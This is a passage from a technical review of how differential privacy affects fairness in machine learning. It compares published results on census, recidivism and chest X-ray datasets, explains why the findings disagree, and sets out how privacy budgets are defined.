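An earlier paper by most of the same team gives detailed results for Adult. Eponeshnikov, Sabitov and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Accuracy, Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning through Adversarial Learning*, encoded the census records, trained a logistic regression on them to predict high incomes, and compared women with men. The private results below combine budgets of 1, 3, 10 and 30, which performed similarly. (Gaps are averages in percentage points, with the range in brackets.)

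| | Statistical parity difference | Equalized odds difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.9 | 11.7 | 85.3% |
| Fair encoder | 9.7 (6.4–13.6) | 8.4 (5.5–10.7) | 81.0% |
| Fair encoder with DP-SGD | 5.9 (0.0–16.3) | 10.3 (0.8–33.5) | 77.7% |

Adding privacy narrowed one gap and widened the other. The narrowing may be partly due to levelling down. About 76% of the people in the Adult dataset have low incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be almost as accurate as the private models. The ranges also leave out some failures, because the team retrained any network that was no more than 50% accurate or had a fairness gap above 2%.

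The stated budgets don't cover the whole procedure either. The team added noise to the encoder and classifier, and in some tests to the adversary, but describes no noise for the logistic regression, which reuses the training records. An adversary trained without noise can also pass information about individual records to the encoder. DP-SGD protects the encoder's parameters but not the codes it computes for particular people, so a company that received the encoded file would have an unprotected code for every person in it.

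The alternative is to add noise to each person's $Z$, as *Privacy for Fairness* (2024) does under local differential privacy. This protects the code itself, and it also guarantees some fairness. If no two people's noisy codes differ in probability by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, then

$$D\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

At $\varepsilon=1$, no classifier using the codes can have a statistical parity difference above 46 points. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit is 5 points. The same limit applies to the difference in approval rates between people who would repay and people who would default, so a budget small enough to guarantee fairness this way would make the model nearly useless. The bank's model in the first example approved 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, a 60-point difference that is impossible with a budget below about 1.39.

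### Grouping similar records

Anonymisation usually changes the records directly. A table is $k$-anonymous if every record matches at least $k-1$ others on the attributes that could identify someone. Software achieves this by generalising values (an age of 34 becomes 30–39) and deleting records that still stand out. This may not be enough to protect privacy. If everyone in a matching set defaulted on a loan, anyone who knows that a neighbour is in the set learns that the neighbour defaulted. Two stricter rules address this. Under $\ell$-diversity, every set must contain at least $\ell$ different outcomes, and under $t$-closeness, the mix of outcomes in every set must be close to the mix in the whole table.

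Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, applied all three rules to Adult, COMPAS and ACSIncome, a newer set of census records. They treated every attribute except the outcome as identifying, and usually allowed the software to delete up to 20% of the records. They trained models on the anonymised data, tested them on records generalised in the same way, and averaged the results of 40 runs.

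On Adult, anonymisation made the gaps between women and men much larger. With $k=100$, the equal opportunity difference rose from about 20 points to nearly 80, and the statistical parity difference rose from 38 to almost 68. Between racial groups in Adult, both gaps rose only slightly, and only for some values of $k$. The effect was also milder on COMPAS and ACSIncome, where at least two of the three group measures got worse.

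(The paper's abstract describes a deterioration of "up to four orders of magnitude", but the increase from 20 to 80 points is fourfold. A gap can't exceed 100 points, so a ten-thousandfold increase would have to start from 0.01 points or less.)

Arcolezi and his co-authors attribute the damage to generalising and deleting records, which distorts the relationship between group, attributes and outcome. In an extreme case, generalisation could leave the bank's model with only each applicant's group. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, the most accurate model would then approve everyone in A and refuse everyone in B.

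Small groups are also harder to match. Suppose $k=10$ and only three borrowers in group B have similar records, each with an income of €20,000. The software must combine them with at least seven others. If those seven belong to group A and earn €40,000 each, and the software replaces each income with the average, all ten borrowers appear to earn €34,000. Deleting the three records avoids this error but leaves those borrowers out of the training data. In the audit, allowing more deletions had mixed effects on group fairness.

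Individual fairness mostly improved, since people with identical records get identical predictions. Arcolezi and colleagues warn against interpreting this as better treatment, because the software may have erased differences that mattered.

Microaggregation replaces values with the average of a small cluster, as in the income example. In *Fair and Private Data Preprocessing through Microaggregation*, González-Zelaya, Salas and colleagues (2024) report using it to achieve both fairness and privacy on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, with a small loss of predictive performance. The audit also uses two of these datasets, so the data alone probably don't explain the different conclusions. A method that accounts for fairness when changing records can avoid some of the harm caused by one that only looks for matches.

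The audit doesn't test whether anonymisation stops membership inference. The value of $k$ describes the published table and can't be converted into a privacy budget, because adding one borrower may change how coarsely the software groups many others.

### Synthetic data from noisy tables

Instead of changing the real records, the bank can replace them with DP synthetic data, artificial records sampled from a privately fitted model. For data about people, one of the most successful approaches is to build the model from small tables of counts. It works as follows:

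1. Choose combinations of a few attributes, such as group and repayment, or job and repayment.
2. Count the real borrowers in each cell of each table and add random noise to the counts.
3. Fit a probability distribution over all the attributes that agrees as closely as possible with the noisy tables.
4. Sample as many artificial borrowers from it as needed.

The MST method links the attributes in a tree and measures a table for each linked pair. Its successor, AIM, works in rounds, each time measuring a table that the current model reproduces badly. Using the real data to choose tables also takes up some of the privacy budget.

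The noise distorts rare combinations more than common ones because it has the same scale in every cell. Suppose the bank measures three tables with a total budget of $\varepsilon=1$, split equally. One borrower changes one count in each table by 1, so the bank can use Laplace noise with a scale of 3, which has a standard deviation of about 4.2. This is less than 0.1% of a count of 5,000 but 85% of a count of 5. The count of 5 also has a 9% chance of falling to zero or below, in which case the combination may vanish from the synthetic data.

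Noise can also add artificial borrowers to empty cells. Half of these cells get a positive count. If the software sets negative counts to zero, each empty cell gains 1.5 borrowers on average, so a table with 1,000 empty cells would gain about 1,500 borrowers of types that don't exist in the data, before any rescaling.

Some information is lost even without noise. Suppose that of 5,000 borrowers who repaid, 500 belong to group B and 250 are self-employed, all of them in group B. Tables of group by repayment and job by repayment don't record this overlap. A model fitted only to those tables treats group and job as unrelated among repayers, so it gives an expected count of just $500\times 250/5000=25$ self-employed repayers in group B. A lender that trained on the synthetic data would have a tenth as many examples of such borrowers repaying.

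These errors can make a minority larger or smaller relative to the majority, depending on the method. Ganev and colleagues (2021) compared three generators in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*. PrivBayes, which uses noisy tables, increased the relative size of small classes and subgroups. PATE-GAN, which uses neural networks, reduced it, and DP-WGAN, another neural network method, had mixed effects. Stricter privacy and less balanced data made the distortions worse. With an imbalance of 0.1, PATE-GAN failed to learn an entire class even with weak privacy protection.

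PrivBayes may enlarge minority groups because of the artificial borrowers in empty cells. If so, the extra records add little real information about those groups.

*Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Bullwinkel et al., 2022) examines models trained on the output of four generators. Three of the generators often made the models less fair, and the less fair results tended to occur when the output had a smaller share of minority records. Changing the real data before generation to encourage more balanced output reduced the unfairness without much loss of accuracy. As with reweighing, the privacy guarantee would have to cover that step too. The fourth generator, MST, gave fairness and accuracy close to those of the real data without any such change.

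Pereira and colleagues (2023) also compared the two families in *Assessment of Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Utility and Fairness*. Compared with neural generators, methods based on tables tended to preserve accuracy within subgroups and often kept or improved group fairness, according to Angelozzi and Arcolezi's summary. These studies measure the harm but don't try to repair it in the finished model. Angelozzi and Arcolezi's own benchmark tests such repairs.

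### Starting from pre-trained features

With images, developers can train a network on a public dataset, then use DP-SGD to adapt it to the private one. The network already recognises edges, textures and shapes, so it has less to learn from the noisy steps. This should help small groups in particular, because good starting features lead to smaller errors and smaller gradients, which lose less to clipping.

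Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, pre-trained a network on 14 million ordinary photographs and adapted it to two collections of chest X-rays. The loss of accuracy was small:

| AUC | No privacy | $\varepsilon=8$ | $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (224,000 images) | 89.97% | 89.24% | 86.34% |
| MIMIC-CXR (377,000 images) | 81.14% | 79.53% | 76.40% |

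The team then compared each subgroup's AUC with the AUC for all patients. They defined the MIMIC-CXR subgroups by age, sex, race and insurance, including some combinations. Across 20 training runs at $\varepsilon=8$, the private and non-private models had about the same disparities on average, even in small subgroups.

The worst cases on MIMIC-CXR are less reassuring than the averages. The largest disparity grew as privacy tightened from $\varepsilon=8$ to $\varepsilon=0.5$. The private models had smaller maximum disparities by age and insurance than the non-private models, but larger ones by race and sex.

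Equal AUCs don't guarantee equal diagnoses either. If a model gave every patient in one group a slightly lower score, that group's AUC would stay the same, but a fixed threshold would miss more of its sick patients.

Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2023), in *Private, fair and accurate*, reached a similar conclusion with 193,311 chest X-rays from a German hospital. Their network, pre-trained on MIMIC-CXR, had an average AUC of 89.71% without privacy, 87.36% at $\varepsilon=7.89$ and 83.13% at $\varepsilon=0.29$. They measured fairness by the accuracy gap, although they call it the statistical parity difference. All the models were slightly less accurate for patients over 70, and this disadvantage stayed about the same as privacy became stricter. Although patients under 30 were the smallest age group, they had the most accurate diagnoses, and their advantage grew with stricter privacy.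 The team suggests that these patients' X-rays are clearer and easier to read.

The same team used models without pre-training to detect pancreatic cancer in 1,625 abdominal scans. At $\varepsilon=8$, the private model was not significantly worse than the ordinary one, but at about $\varepsilon=1$ it began to disadvantage older patients. This fits the idea that pre-training protects weaker groups, but the dataset was also more than 100 times smaller.

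The privacy budgets for the chest X-rays apply to single images, but the hospital had 4.3 images per patient on average, and a patient's protection weakens with each additional image. For a patient with four images, a budget of 0.29 becomes 1.16, and 7.89 becomes about 32, ignoring $\delta$.

These favourable results may not be typical of medicine. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (2025), a review of 74 studies, finds that privacy reduces performance more for some demographic subgroups than for others, by amounts that vary with the data and the task. Most of the studies don't examine fairness.

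### How much the starting point matters

In a larger follow-up, *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) tested whether any kind of pre-training is enough. They used 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets to train the same network from five starting points. The table gives AUCs in per cent, averaged over the datasets. The age gap is the difference between the best and worst of three age bands, and the worst subgroup is the lowest-scoring sex or age band.

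| Starting point | AUC, no privacy | AUC, $\varepsilon\le 1$ | Age gap, no privacy | Age gap, $\varepsilon\le 1$ | Worst subgroup, $\varepsilon\le 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.9 | 52.1 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 49.8 |
| Labelled photographs | 84.6 | 66.8 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 61.3 |
| Unlabelled web images | 85.7 | 73.2 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 66.3 |
| Chest X-rays | 87.1 | 82.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 78.2 |
| Chest X-rays, trained privately | 84.4 | 77.2 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 69.7 |

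The network that started from random values had the smallest age gap under privacy, but it was hardly better than guessing for anyone. Among the pre-trained networks, the one that started from chest X-rays had the smallest age gap and by far the best results for its worst subgroup. Sex gaps were smaller than age gaps from every starting point, at 0.5 to 1.9 points.

Even with the best starting point, privacy lowered performance slightly more for the worst subgroup than for patients overall (5.9 points against 5.1). The increase in the age gap, from 3.9 to 4.4 points, is small enough that another training run might reverse it. The team's error estimates come from resampling the test images, whereas Berrada and colleagues repeated the training. The networks pre-trained on chest X-rays also used a lower learning rate under privacy, which may explain some of their lead.

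Tuning and the amount of pre-training may also matter a great deal. On CheXpert, the network pre-trained on labelled photographs lost 14.6 points when moved to a privacy budget of about 1. Berrada and colleagues' network, also pre-trained on photographs, lost 3.6 points on CheXpert, but they used about ten times as many photographs and very large batches.

### The people in the pre-training data

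Pre-training has a serious privacy problem. The privacy budget covers only the data used to adapt the network, so it doesn't protect someone whose image was in the pre-training set, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Berrada and colleagues acknowledge this but don't consider it a major limitation, because non-sensitive public datasets are widely available.

That answer is weaker when the best pre-training data are medical records. Both studies led by Tayebi Arasteh pre-trained on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of hospital patients' X-rays. Removing names and giving researchers access does not make such images anonymous in the European board's sense. Collections of web images can also include identifiable people who never agreed to have their images used.

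Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore included the last starting point in the table, a network pre-trained on the same X-rays with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=7.93$ to protect the patients in that data. At the strictest budget, its overall AUC was 10.4 points higher than that of the network pre-trained on labelled photographs. But compared with ordinary pre-training on X-rays, private pre-training lowered the average AUC by 4.9 points and the worst subgroup's by 8.5.

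## Why fairness results under private training disagree

A bank that wants to know whether private training will make its lending model less fair can find published evidence for either answer. This is partly because the effect varies with the data, and partly because researchers set up and score their experiments so differently that two teams can reach opposite conclusions from the same dataset.

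### A dispute about tuning

Before training a neural network, a developer chooses settings such as the number of layers, the learning rate, the batch size and, for DP-SGD, the clipping limit. Tuning means trying many combinations and keeping the one that scores best. Most early studies of disparate impact tuned the settings for ordinary training and then reused them for private training.

Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, tested whether reusing settings from ordinary training was part of the problem. On each of five datasets, they trained an ordinary network tuned for AUC, a private network with the same settings, and a private network with settings tuned for private training. The table gives the AUC (in per cent) and the equalized odds difference (in points), averaged over ten training runs. ACS Employment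 and ACS Income are US census data on whether people have a job and how much they earn.

| Dataset | AUC: ordinary | AUC: private, reused | AUC: private, retuned | Gap: ordinary | Gap: private, reused | Gap: private, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Employment | 88.4 | 81.1 | 87.0 | 58.8 | 66.2 | 28.7 |
| ACS Income | 88.8 | 81.6 | 88.2 | 43.6 | 85.0 | 37.6 |
| Law school | 83.4 | 77.6 | 79.6 | 25.5 | 28.5 | 19.8 |
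| Adult | 90.6 | 84.8 | 90.1 | 78.5 | 80.1 | 80.0 |
| COMPAS | 69.0 | 53.5 | 68.6 | 55.9 | 39.1 | 37.3 |

Retuning recovered most of the lost AUC on every dataset except the law-school one. The team measured four kinds of gap on each dataset. The retuned private networks had a smaller average gap than the ordinary ones in 15 of the 20 comparisons. The team concluded that private training does not have to make models less fair, and suggested that clipping and noise keep a network from fitting the majority groups too closely.

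Demelius and colleagues retested this on six datasets at $\varepsilon=5$. For private training, they tried 384 combinations of settings on each of the three smaller tabular datasets and 150 random combinations on each of the other three. They trained every network five times. In the table below, "wider" means that private training with reused settings significantly widened the gap. "Reduced" means that retuning significantly narrowed it again, and "removed" means that the retuned private network did no worse than the ordinary one. The AUC row describes networks chosen for their AUC, and the other rows describe those chosen for accuracy.

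| Gap | Adult | Law school | COMPAS | ACS Employment | CelebA | MNIST, few 8s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wider, reduced | No change | Wider, removed | No change | Wider | Wider |
| AUC | No change | No change | Wider, removed | Wider | Wider, reduced | Wider |
| Statistical parity | Wider, removed | No change | No change | Wider | No change | Not applicable |
| Equalized odds | Wider, removed | No change | No change | Wider | Wider | Not applicable |

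Retuning improved overall performance on all six datasets but did not reliably improve fairness. On ACS Employment, it improved none of the fairness measures.

The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Santana de Oliveira and his co-authors give good evidence that a private model can be as fair as an ordinary one. Demelius and colleagues asked whether developers can rely on retuning to achieve this, and found that they can't. They also ran significance tests on the earlier team's published figures and found that reused settings had significantly widened the AUC gap on only two of the five datasets, ACS Income and Adult, and that retuning had solved the problem only on ACS Income.

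### The choice of metric

On Adult, private training with reused settings widened the accuracy gap between women and men from 11.3 to 12.0 points, while the AUC gap stayed at just under 5 points. On ACS Employment, the AUC gap widened and the accuracy gap did not change significantly. A team that reported only one of these measures would have found harm on one dataset and none on the other.

The gap between groups can be much larger in accuracy than in AUC. On MNIST, the private networks with reused settings were 33 points less accurate on the 8s than on the 2s, but the AUC gap between the two digits was only about 1 point. This is probably because AUC depends only on ranking. The AUC for 8s is high if the network gives images of 8s a higher score for "8" than it gives images of other digits. But the network still misclassifies an 8 if another digit gets a higher score on that image.

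Fairness interventions can also appear to help or harm depending on the measure. Angelozzi and Arcolezi compared models trained on differentially private synthetic data with and without a fairness intervention, in about 21,000 matched pairs. On average, the interventions narrowed the equal opportunity difference by 11.9 points and the statistical parity difference by 8.8 points, but widened the accuracy gap by 2.0 points. Many of the studies that Yao and Juarez reviewed report only the accuracy gap.

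### Reused and retuned settings

Whether to reuse the non-private model's training settings or retune them depends on the purpose of the study. A researcher who wants to know how clipping and noise affect a particular network should keep everything else the same. A bank considering private training needs results from retuned models, because those show what to expect if it does the training competently, though tuning on private data uses up some of the privacy budget.

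Studies also differ in how they train the networks with reused settings. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues trained the final retuned networks at $\varepsilon=5$. They estimated that tuning and final training together used a total privacy budget of $\varepsilon=27$, so they trained the networks with reused settings at $\varepsilon=27$ to match. Those networks did worse despite the looser budget in training, so the benefit of good settings may be larger than the table suggests. Demelius and colleagues trained both kinds at $\varepsilon=5$, but chose the best of three clipping limits for the networks with reused settings.

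The clipping limit used for the baseline largely explains the result for ACS Employment. With the best limit, the private network was already 83.19% accurate, and retuning the other settings raised this only to 83.25%. With the worst limit, accuracy was 66.3% and the accuracy gap was 8.8 points, compared with 0.7 points after retuning. A study that started with the worst limit would have reported a large gain in fairness from tuning.

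On COMPAS, the ordinary network was 65.3% accurate. Private training with the same settings lowered accuracy to 54.6%, but retuning raised it to 64.8%. Across the full range of settings, Demelius and colleagues found that the accuracy gap varied much less among private networks chosen for their own accuracy than among those that reused the best ordinary networks' settings. Retuning therefore makes the gap more predictable, even when it doesn't close it.

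Settings also affect tests of proposed remedies. Esipova and colleagues proposed scaling all gradients by a common factor instead of clipping them, and tested this method with fixed settings. Once Demelius and colleagues tuned both methods, scaling had a significantly smaller accuracy gap than clipping on only two of six datasets, CelebA and MNIST. On MNIST the gap fell from 36.3 to 25.6 points. Scaling rarely did harm, so it remains a reasonable choice.

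Researchers still reuse ordinary models' settings for private models. Suleymanov and colleagues did this in their July 2026 study so that they could compare the two directly. Some of the collapses in accuracy they found may therefore come from unsuitable settings as well as from privacy.

### The ordinary model used for comparison

The size of a disparate impact depends on the ordinary model as much as on the private one. In Demelius and colleagues' COMPAS test, the accuracy gap between women and men was 4.9 points for the tuned ordinary network, 11.5 points for the private network with reused settings, and 2.7 points for the retuned private network. Private training therefore either more than doubled the gap or nearly halved it, depending on whether the private network was retuned.

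Private training can look harmless when the non-private model used for comparison is already poor. On MNIST, private training lowered accuracy and widened the fairness gap with every combination of settings except those that already gave poor results without privacy.

Comparing a private model with an ordinary one also doesn't show whether the ordinary model was acceptable to begin with. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues' ordinary network had an equalized odds difference of nearly 59 points on ACS Employment, so a private model could halve that difference and still be very unfair.

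### Which groups the researchers compare

Santana de Oliveira and colleagues measured an equalized odds difference of 78.5 points for ordinary networks tuned for AUC on Adult. Demelius and colleagues later measured 7.6 points for the same kind of network on the same dataset. The earlier study divided people into ten combinations of race and sex and reported the largest gap between any two of them, while the later one compared women with men.

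The smallest of those ten groups had 42 people in the test data, and few of them would have had high incomes. For the retuned private network, the largest gap was exactly 80 points in all ten training runs, which could happen if, for example, the network correctly identified four of the five high earners in one group and none in another. The apparent lack of progress on Adult may therefore depend on predictions for only a few people.

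The largest gap among many groups is also biased upwards, because it compares whichever groups happen to have the most extreme results. On ACS Employment, the team published results for 16 groups, four of which had only 15 to 20 people in the test data. If a network predicted "employed" for half of every group in the population, sampling error alone would make the largest gap in such a test set about 28 points on average. The team measured 43.8 points for the ordinary network and 31.5 for the retuned private one. Averaging ten training runs doesn't remove this error, because every run uses the same test records.

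Small groups are worth including because a comparison of women with men can hide serious harm to, say, Native Hawaiian women. But if a study reports only the largest gap between groups, readers can't tell such harm from chance.

On ACS Employment, the dataset where the two teams' findings differ most, the teams studied different groups. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues used race and sex, while Demelius and colleagues compared people who have difficulty seeing, about 2% of the data, with everyone else. Retuning may help with one kind of gap and not with the other.

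### How researchers prepare the data

A dataset's name doesn't fully identify the data. Angelozzi and Arcolezi's benchmark and Suleymanov and colleagues' audit, both from July 2026, use COMPAS to predict reoffending, but the first has 5,050 records and 7 attributes, while the second has 6,172 records and 11 features. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues' version, going by their group sizes, has 7,213 records.

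| Study | COMPAS records | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Santana de Oliveira and colleagues | 7,213 | Six combinations of race and sex |
| Angelozzi and Arcolezi | 5,050 | African-American and Caucasian defendants |
| Suleymanov and colleagues | 6,172 | Caucasian and other defendants, or women and men |

Angelozzi and Arcolezi kept only African-American and Caucasian defendants. Their seven attributes include the outcome, so their models have six inputs. One input is the risk category that the COMPAS software had already given each defendant, so a model can partly copy the software's rating. Suleymanov and colleagues used the standard preparation in AIF360.

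Removing or merging groups changes the gap directly. In the bank example from the first section, the model approved 50% of group A and 32 of the 100 people in group B. Suppose it also approved 25 of the 50 people in a group C. A researcher who dropped group C would report a statistical parity difference of 18 points. A researcher who merged groups B and C would report 12 points, because the model approved 57 of those 150 people, or 38%.

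Papers can also define the outcome differently. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues use ACS Income data from California, and their outcome is whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year. Angelozzi and Arcolezi use ACS Income data from Utah and set the threshold at the median, about \$38,000. That threshold makes half of the people in the Utah data high earners, so a model that gave everyone the same prediction would be about 50% accurate. In the California data, its accuracy would depend on the share of people who earn more than \$50,000.

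Researchers also have to decide which outcome is "positive". In COMPAS, Santana de Oliveira and colleagues count rearrest as positive, although it is the bad outcome for the defendant. Their true positive rate is the share of rearrested people whom the model flags. If another team counted not being rearrested as positive, its equal opportunity difference would be calculated from the defendants who were not rearrested.

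### How much of a gap is chance

Even if two teams agreed on all these choices, they would get somewhat different gaps. Suppose a model is 80% accurate for both groups, and the test data contain 1,000 people from one group and 100 from the other. The 95% margin of error on the accuracy gap is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{1000}+\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{100}}\approx 0.082,$$

or about 8 points either way. A study could easily measure a gap of 6 points when the true gap is zero. The smaller group causes about 91% of the variance, so testing ten times as many people from the larger group would reduce the margin only to 7.9 points. To get it down to 2 points while keeping the same ratio, the researchers would need about 1,700 people from the smaller group and 17,000 from the larger one.

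The margin on a change in the gap can be smaller, because researchers usually test both models on the same people. If private training makes no difference to whether the model is right about a given person, that person adds no error to the measured change. But suppose that 10% of each group switch between right and wrong, in roughly equal numbers each way. The margin of error on the change in the gap is then

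$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{1000}+\frac{0.1}{100}}\approx 0.065,$$

which is still 6.5 points. Many of the changes in published tables are smaller than that, although some studies have much larger test sets.

The accuracy gap also varies between training runs, because each run starts from different random values and DP-SGD adds fresh noise. In Demelius and colleagues' tests, the gap's standard deviation across runs was under 0.2 points for the retuned private networks on Adult but 4.7 points on MNIST. With a standard deviation of 4 points across runs, the margin of error for a single gap in the example would rise from 8 to about 11 points. Averaging five runs would reduce it to about 9, but more runs could not reduce it below 8, because that part of the error comes from the test records.

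A significance test may not account for both variation in training and the choice of test records. Demelius and colleagues compared two sets of five training runs on one fixed test set, so their tests account only for variation in training. On Adult, the accuracy gap widened by 0.7 points. This was significant because the runs agreed closely, but the result might not hold for a different sample of people.

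They also ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. Of 65 comparisons between the gaps in ordinary networks and those in private networks with reused settings, 29 showed significant harm. If privacy had no effect, about three would do so by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall finding, but any single result could be a false positive. "No change" in the table means only that they did not detect a change in five runs. On MNIST, for example, the measured accuracy gap rose from 33.4 to 36.3 points after retuning, but the runs varied too much to tell whether retuning widened it.

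### Comparing with a model that learns nothing

Some private models are so inaccurate that their fairness figures mean very little. *FAIRPLAI* (Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that lets people choose among models with different levels of privacy and fairness. On the Adult dataset, accuracy fell from 80% for the ordinary model to 51% for the model that was both private and fair. The paper presents this drop as a result of enforcing fairness and privacy together.

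About 75% of the people in Adult have low incomes, so a model that always predicted a low income would be 24 points more accurate than the private and fair model, with no gap in statistical parity or equalized odds and $\varepsilon=0$. Anyone choosing from the system's range of models would need to know that. (The trivial model would still have an accuracy gap, because it would be right about 88% of women and 69% of men.)

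*FAIRPLAI*'s other figures for Adult are hard to reconcile with this one. Accuracy ranges from 54% to 68% in a test of private models with budgets from 0.1 to 10. But a table of models that the system selected at $\varepsilon=1$ lists 82%, higher than the ordinary model's 80%. Sanchez and colleagues tested several types of model, so the figures may describe different types.

A trivial model also gives a way to judge less extreme results. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy $a$ and a statistical parity difference of $g$, and always predicting the commoner outcome has accuracy $a_0$. A developer could keep the ordinary model's prediction for a random share $\lambda$ of people and predict the commoner outcome for the rest. The result would be

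$$\text{accuracy}=\lambda a+(1-\lambda)a_0,\qquad \text{gap}=\lambda g.$$

The gaps in true and false positive rates shrink by the same factor. Mixing takes no skill and helps nobody, so a private or fair model should be more accurate than a mixture with the same gap.

Some fairness gains under private training are no better than those from replacing some of an ordinary model's predictions with a constant prediction. In Demelius and colleagues' COMPAS test, private training with reused settings cut the statistical parity difference from 26.4 to 5.0 points, but accuracy fell from 65.3% to 54.6%. Always predicting "no rearrest" would score about 52%. Keeping the ordinary network's predictions for 19% of defendants and predicting "no rearrest" for the rest would give the same 5-point gap and 54.5% accuracy, about the same as the private network. Eponeshnikov and colleagues' private fair encoder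 did worse than such a mixture. It was 77.7% accurate on Adult with a gap of 5.9 points, while a mixture based on their original model would reach about 79% with the same gap.

AUC can fail to reveal that a model makes the same prediction for everyone. At the clipping limit that gave the lowest AUC, Demelius and colleagues' private networks on Adult still had an AUC of 81%, but they predicted a low income for everybody, so their gaps in statistical parity and equalized odds were zero. The networks could still rank people fairly well, but nobody's score reached the threshold for a positive prediction.

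### What the literature as a whole can support

Yao and Juarez searched for studies of how differential privacy changes disparities between groups, and kept 20 of the more than 200 papers they found. They kept so few partly because they included only work on supervised learning that helps to identify the causes, and left out methods that simply combine privacy with fair training. They write that differences in fairness definitions, private algorithms and experimental settings often lead to seemingly contradictory results.

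Some contradictions occur within a single study. According to the survey, Farrand and colleagues found that even a slight imbalance between groups could produce a disparity under DP-SGD. In smile detection, however, the disparity grew significantly only when one group was 999 times as large as the other.

The survey identifies just one study that compared the disparate impact of DP-SGD with that of another private algorithm under the same conditions. Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021), in *DP-SGD vs PATE*, used unbalanced versions of MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. PATE works as follows:

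1. Split the private records into separate parts and train a "teacher" model on each.
2. Have the teachers vote on the labels of some public records, and add noise to the votes.
3. Train a "student" model on the public records with the winning labels, and release only the student.

In PATE, each person's record is used to train only one teacher model, so it can change at most one vote on each public record, and a modest amount of noise can hide that change. PATE also reduced accuracy more for small groups than for large ones, but the effect was much less severe than with DP-SGD.

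PATE and DP-SGD were probably not compared under the same conditions, because PATE needs unlabelled public data, which DP-SGD does not use and which a bank or hospital may not have. *Personalized DP-SGD using Sampling Mechanisms* (2023) makes this point and tries to correct for the difference by pre-training its own version of DP-SGD on the public data. That version reached about 75% accuracy on SVHN, against 63–66% for a version of PATE, and was about one point behind on MNIST. The test measured only overall accuracy, and both methods gave different people different privacy budgets. Still, the results suggest that public data could account for part of PATE's fairness advantage.

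*DP-SGD vs PATE: Which Has Less Disparate Impact on GANs?* (2021) compared the two approaches in networks that generate images of digits and also found smaller disparities with PATE overall. But as privacy became stricter, the PATE generator worsened the imbalance between common and rare digits, while the DP-SGD generator produced more equal numbers of each.

In another study described in the survey's text, Mangold and colleagues tested DP-SGD and output perturbation, which adds noise to a finished model, on CelebA and on census records. They found no significant difference between the two private methods in the accuracy gap, statistical parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds.

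## Why privacy figures from different studies are not on one scale

Two models with the same privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, can protect people very differently, because $\varepsilon$ depends on what the guarantee covers and how engineers calculated it. Researchers who compare private algorithms still usually give each one the same budget. NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidance on interpreting such guarantees, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). In announcing it, NIST said that a lack of standards can make differential privacy harder to use effectively.

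### Adding a record or replacing one

Differential privacy compares the outputs from two "neighbouring" datasets. In the definition given earlier, one dataset has a record that the other lacks, which NIST calls *unbounded differential privacy*. Under what NIST calls *bounded differential privacy*, the datasets are the same size but differ in one person's data.

Replacing a record amounts to removing it and adding another, so a budget of $\varepsilon$ for adding or removing a record implies a budget of at most $2\varepsilon$ for replacing one. However, $\delta$ also rises, to $(1+e^{\varepsilon})\delta$. With $\varepsilon=8$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the budget becomes 16 and $\delta$ becomes about 0.03, and a $\delta$ that large is far too weak a guarantee to be useful.

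Engineers can get a better figure by analysing the particular algorithm. In DP-SGD, adding or removing a borrower changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most $C$. Replacing one can change the sum by up to $2C$, if the old and new gradients point in opposite directions, while the noise stays the same. For Gaussian noise with $\delta$ fixed at $10^{-5}$, a privacy budget of 1 for adding or removing a borrower becomes about 2.2 for replacing one, and a budget of 4 becomes about 9.

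The right definition depends on what the attacker wants to learn. The definition based on adding or removing a record applies when the attacker wants to know whether someone borrowed from the bank. If the attacker already knows about the loan and wants to know whether the person defaulted, the two possible datasets are the same size, so the replacement budget applies.

Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) tested this difference in *Beyond Membership*. They retrained the last layer of an image network 2,500 times with differential privacy, using 500 photographs. Half the runs included a chosen record, and half included a replacement designed to be easy to tell apart from it. With large batches, the measured leakage exceeded the add-or-remove budget but stayed within the replacement budget. This did not violate the add-or-remove guarantee, because the attack tested for a replaced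 record, which that budget does not cover. But most software, including Opacus, reports the add-or-remove figure, so a developer who wants to protect outcomes such as loan defaults could overestimate the protection.

### One record or one person

A guarantee for single records protects a person fully only if that person has just one record. Suppose a borrower has five loans in the bank's data and the budget is $\varepsilon=1$ per loan, with $\delta=10^{-5}$. The general bound for that borrower is $\varepsilon=5$, and $\delta$ grows about 86-fold, to 0.0009. The chest X-ray studies had the same problem, because their budgets covered single images and many patients had several.

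Near and Darais (2023), in the draft NIST guidelines, say that protecting everything a person contributes is an excellent default. They consider the choice between protecting records and protecting people to be, in many ways, more important than the value of $\varepsilon$. A bank can protect everything a borrower contributes by keeping at most $k$ loans per borrower and adding enough noise to hide all $k$. A limit that resets every month gives weaker protection because it doesn't hide behaviour the borrower repeats from month to month.

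### The choice of δ

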